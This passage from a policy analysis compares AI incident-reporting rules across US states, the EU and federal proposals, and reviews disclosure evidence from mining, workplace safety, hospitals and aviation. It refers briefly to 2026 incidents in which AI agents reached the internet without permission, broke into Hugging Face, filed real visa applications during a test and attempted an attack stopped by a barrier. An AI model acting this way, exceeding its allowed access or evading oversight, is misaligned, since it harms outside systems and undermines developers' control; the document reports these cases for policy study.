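|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet without permission (May) | Probably no report | Probably no report | Control incident |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Below the threshold, according to California | OpenAI notified the authorities | Control incident |
| A model files real visa applications during a test | Probably no report | Probably no report | Control incident |
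| A barrier stops an agent's attack inside a test | Probably no report | No report by itself | Control near miss |

Under the federal definition, OpenAI would have had something to report more than six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This timing is the largest practical difference between the definitions, because a report in May could have led someone to ask why the tests were continuing. The practices also recommend that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They cover more of the five steps from unsafe behaviour to correction than any state law does, but they are voluntary.

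Bills in Congress could create binding duties. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would address the gap directly. A Senate proposal would instead establish a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions. That might lead companies to look for problems more carefully, but the government would learn about particular incidents only if officials asked the right questions.

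### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to identify which agent took an action. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of reporting.

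The seven recommendations improve every step except looking at the trace, which was a weak step in several of the 2026 incidents. None of them directly requires a company to monitor its agents or read their transcripts. The EU's Code comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to search police and media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and to make it easy for users to report them. But these sources are useful only after someone outside the company has noticed something.

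Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach of California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that if governments act early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while the state collects evidence for later laws. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to sort it.

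The need to gather evidence is a good reason for a modest first law, but it also makes the high threshold harder to defend, because the law will gather little evidence if the best-documented AI accident of the year does not qualify. Verification is also weak so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit partly answers that objection.

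Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the laws cover the wrong systems because a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how autonomous they are, what tools they have and where people use them. The threshold also becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. With open models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may never see the accident, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to other companies in the supply chain. They are probably right about the risks, but a rule based on autonomy and tools could apply to thousands of small businesses. California does at least require its technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

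### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to requiring reports of near misses is that regulators would receive too many. Anthropic's largest search flagged millions of transcripts for signs of internet access but found only four break-ins, which regulators could miss among the other reports if the rule were loosely worded. A rule could instead require individual reports only when an agent gets past a security barrier or acts on an outside system, and totals for everything else. The EU's Code already allows companies to combine similar incidents in one report and calls for aggregate data on near misses that may be connected to a serious incident.

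Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. The states require little more than the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. Independent investigations are more expensive. The outside investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI to read transcripts, not counting their own time. That is 0.08 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Only serious cases would need such an investigation. The same expense would be a burden for the small businesses that Matias and Zhang's approach might cover.

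Companies have better grounds to worry about liability. Hoefer notes that the more candid a report is about what failed and what engineers knew, the more it helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle may not hold in practice. The fines in New York and Illinois are too small to outweigh the worry. By the formula given earlier, a company that cared only about money and faced a $1 million fine would hide an incident that would cost it $10 million unless the chance of discovery was above 91 per cent. Safe harbours would reduce the cost of reporting, and the Illinois law's whistleblower protection should raise the chance of discovery.

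Confidentiality makes it easier for developers to be candid but limits what other developers can learn. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a confidential report to a state office would not have done so. Regulators could promptly send other developers a technical warning that left out the company's name, but there are so few frontier developers that many recipients would guess it.

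Finally, companies object to following a different law in each state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the New York law "another unique state standard" and contrasts its 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. The conflict is slight for incident reports, because the definitions match and a company that meets the shorter deadline can send nearly the same statement to all four state offices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as New York and California. State and EU law differ more, because an incident can be reportable under one but not the other.

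The state laws also provide a way to replace several reports with one. Each lets state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict on incident reporting, which developers can then choose to follow instead. A developer that does so violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. In principle, a state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that opt in. Illinois's requirements would be the hardest to meet, because the federal standard must also require outside audits.

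No official count of the reports made under these laws appears to have come out by early December 2026, so nobody outside government can yet check how many there are. California's first summary is due from January 1, 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If California's summary lists few incidents or none, that will reflect the law's reporting threshold more than how safely companies develop AI.

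## Studies of whether disclosure rules reduce harm

Disclosure rules could reduce accidents by giving companies a stronger reason to prevent them, or by helping other companies learn from them. Researchers have measured such effects in mines, workplaces and hospitals. Studies of AI companies have mostly measured how much the companies disclose, which is easier than measuring whether disclosure reduces accidents.

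### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. In the December 2025 edition, 34 questions cover how a company built its main model, including the data and computing power it used. The other questions cover the model itself, including tests of its risks (30 questions), and what happens after release (36 questions).

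*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average transparency score of 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89 per cent of them. Companies could then correct the record, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

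The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare because 55 of the 2025 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

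Companies scored worst on disclosing the properties of their training data (15 per cent of the available points), data about how people use their models (25 per cent) and computing power (26 per cent). The answers on risk are more relevant to accidents. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The index scores whether companies disclose security incidents and misuse, but it has no separate question about accidents.

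The index covers each company's flagship model but not the models it uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose what those internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and oversight apply. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model, is a good reason for such disclosure.

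### Quiet changes to safety plans

The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on safety plans that developers write and can revise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions of such plans from seven developers. For eight of the pairs, the developer had also published an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Those eight revisions made 392 changes to the developers' commitments. The published accounts fully identified 36 per cent of the changes and left out 30 per cent. For the other 34 per cent, they typically gave the general topic but not what had changed.

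Google DeepMind originally defined one danger threshold partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. The revised definition referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting those as improvements lowers it to about 48 per cent. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts, 70 per cent of weakenings were not fully identified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

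California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a materially changed plan within 30 days and justify the change, but it does not require them to list every commitment that changed. The share of changes that companies did not fully identify was 60 per cent before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. These figures come from only three revisions before the law and five after, too few to show much about its effect. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently, although other models produced similar totals.

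Zhu recommends requiring companies to provide a complete list of material changes, which would be a small burden for them. But the study does not test whether developers keep their commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether they do are limited because most plans are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

Neither the index nor Zhu's study measures safety or tests whether companies that disclose more have fewer accidents. For instance, IBM earned points for naming the sources of its licensed data, which reveals little about whether an AI agent will delete a customer's files. Comparing the scores with published accidents wouldn't answer the question either, because companies that find more of their accidents look worse, as with crash reports.

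### Safety records in mining companies' financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Congress responded that year by requiring mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records. The mine safety regulator had already been publishing the same information on its website for a decade, so the rule only made the records easier to notice.

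Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate the effect:

effect = change at affected mines − change at other mines

Suppose injuries fall from 50 to 40 at the affected mines and from 50 to 46 at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, 10 − 4, or six fewer injuries. The researchers also accounted for permanent differences between mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year.

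The study found that citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Productivity in coal mines also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

The method assumes that both groups of mines would have followed the same trend without the rule. Their trends were similar from 2000 to mid-2010, which supports the assumption. But public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on the large, well-known companies that file with the SEC. The researchers therefore checked 2006, when Congress responded to earlier mining deaths with a law that applied to every mine. The two groups reacted to that law in the same way, so anger alone is a less likely explanation for the difference after 2010.

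Investors' reactions probably explain part of the effect. Mine owners had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger, and their share prices fell by 0.41 per cent on average after these notices. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds also cut their holdings, by more than twice as much as when the danger appeared only on the regulator's website. Few people visited that site, and anyone who did had to work out which company owned each mine.

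### Press releases about workplace violations

Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces that it and its state counterparts regulate. In 2009 it began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers whose penalties reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. OSHA did not announce the cutoff publicly, so employers could not easily keep their penalties just below it.

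In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise it. If nearby workplaces then behave differently, publicity is the most plausible reason. Because crossing the cutoff did not guarantee a press release, the calculation has to allow for the difference in probability:

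effect of a press release = difference in nearby violations / difference in the chance of a press release

Johnson's 2017 draft estimates that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73 per cent, at each workplace in the same sector within five kilometres. The estimate is the drop in violations above the cutoff divided by the rise in the chance of a press release. With invented figures, if nearby workplaces had 0.8 fewer violations above the cutoff and the chance of a release was 0.5 higher there, each release would prevent 1.6 violations per workplace. Inspections prompted by deaths or other very serious accidents also fell, which suggests that employers had made work safer and not merely complied with more rules.

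The published paper equates one press release with 210 additional inspections, while the draft gave a cautious minimum of 40. Both figures depend on how many workplaces the publicity reaches and how much an inspection achieves, so the finding that violations fell is more reliable than either figure.

The effect depended heavily on who could use the information. In the draft, compliance improved where labour unions were strong but not where they were weak. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in places with robust local newspapers. Customers may matter too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of Starbucks, which stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer.

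### Public reporting by hospitals

Evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and found moderate evidence that public reporting improves patients' outcomes. "Moderate" meant that more than half of the relevant studies found a statistically significant benefit, whatever its size. A stricter review, *Impact of public release of performance data* (Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues, 2018), found the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

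A randomised trial in Ontario was one of the stronger studies in the 2021 review. The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower at hospitals that received public report cards early, but the trial found no significant improvement in deaths from heart failure. In a national US study, by contrast, death rates for three conditions fell by 0.23 percentage points a quarter while hospitals reported only how they treated patients, but by only 0.09 points a quarter after they began to report deaths too.

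During Cleveland's reporting programme, the death rate in hospital after a heart attack fell by 4.1 percentage points, but the death rate after discharge rose by 3.0 points. The overall death rate within 30 days did not change significantly. Measuring only deaths in hospital would have suggested a large improvement.

Doctors can also improve their results by avoiding patients who are likely to die. After New York published surgeons' heart bypass results, racial and ethnic gaps in who received the operation widened by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points compared with other states. Prang and colleagues attribute this to surgeons avoiding high-risk patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) also lists avoiding high-risk cases as a possible side effect of publishing results.

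The usual remedy is to compare actual deaths with the number expected for each surgeon's patients. A surgeon with eight deaths when ten were expected then looks better than one with three deaths when two were expected. New York already made this adjustment, but surgeons may not have trusted it to account for their hardest cases.

Public reporting does not always lead doctors to avoid high-risk patients. When England published individual surgeons' results for bowel cancer operations, the share of patients who died within 90 days fell from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent. Patients' predicted risk of death stayed at 2.7 per cent, so surgeons do not seem to have improved their figures by choosing easier cases.

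### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation combines public investigations with a confidential system for learning from smaller mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

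The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove identifying information before they add a report to the public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can correct it.

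The FAA does not use reports sent to NASA to punish people, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule can also avoid a fine or licence suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, unless the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

The number of aviation incident reports cannot be used to measure how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows what share of events people choose to report. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more people know about the reporting system or fear a penalty. Several people may also report the same event.

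Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, and investigators publish the probable cause. Because reporting is compulsory and serious crashes are hard to hide, the NTSB can calculate a meaningful accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by estimated flight hours. Investigations cannot cover the far larger number of mistakes that cause no harm.

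Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also introduced better aircraft, training and collision warnings during those years, so the trend does not show how many accidents confidential reporting prevented. The case for such reporting relies more on specific hazards that people reported and others corrected.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

In the mining and OSHA studies, outsiders knew which company had the problem and could penalize it. The summaries that California, New York and Illinois will publish omit companies' names, so customers, employees and investors cannot respond in the same way. Confidential reports may still help regulators and other developers learn, as they do in aviation. A sensible system for AI would probably follow aviation in using public reports that name the company for serious accidents and confidential reports for near misses.

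People who report AI incidents would need a different kind of protection than pilots do. The FAA can protect a pilot from losing a licence, but an engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose. The engineer may fear losing their job and the company may fear lawsuits, so protection would have to cover both.

Publicity also works better when managers know what to change. In one press release, OSHA criticised a poultry plant for lacking standard guardrails, a fault with an obvious remedy. An AI developer can restrict an agent's internet access or tell staff to stop a test after an alert, and publicity could encourage both. Publicity is less likely to fix a model's tendency to break rules when nobody knows how to remove that tendency reliably.

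If regulators publish the number of incidents in each company's tests, a company can improve its record by running fewer difficult tests, just as the New York surgeons could improve theirs by refusing difficult patients. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum set of difficult tests and by publishing how many runs each company made, as AISI did for its own tests.

Even if a rule worked, researchers would struggle to show it. The number of rare, independent accidents varies from year to year by roughly the square root of the average. If a rule cut accidents from 100 to 87 a year, the same percentage fall as in mining injuries, the difference of 13 would be slightly smaller than the typical random variation in that difference (√(100 + 87) ≈ 13.7). Researchers would need roughly 870 accidents in the earlier period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but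 reports of only a handful of serious AI break-ins were published in 2026.

Near misses are more common than accidents, and researchers could use them to study disclosure rules, much as Christensen and colleagues used mine-safety citations. They would need a stable definition, but state, EU and federal definitions of an incident still differ. Someone other than the company would also have to count the near misses. Inspectors visit underground mines in the US at least four times a year, whereas AI developers mostly find and count their own incidents.

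A successful rule could even appear to fail. Suppose it reduces real incidents from 100 to 80, while better monitoring raises the share that companies find from 20 to 40 per cent. Reported incidents then rise from 20 to 32. Auditors could correct for this by planting harmless test incidents and measuring how many the company catches:

estimated real incidents = reported incidents / share of test incidents caught

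The estimated number of incidents is 20 / 0.2 = 100 before the rule and 32 / 0.4 = 80 after it. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the planted incidents resemble real ones, and auditors would have to repeat the tests whenever a new model behaved differently.

Finding a comparison group is harder still. Christensen and colleagues could follow the same mines for years and compare the mines of 151 companies with mines whose owners did not have to file the reports. There are few frontier developers, they replace their models within months, and most sell in every place with a new reporting law. Too few companies are close to the laws' cutoffs for revenue and computing power to allow a comparison like the one Johnson made.

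The effect of disclosure rules on harm is easier to study in automated cars than in AI agents. Crashes are easier to count than an agent's unauthorised actions, several companies operate similar services, and insurers hold records that do not depend on what a company tells the regulator. With each fleet's mileage, a researcher could use insurance claims to test whether publishing fuller crash reports makes the cars safer.
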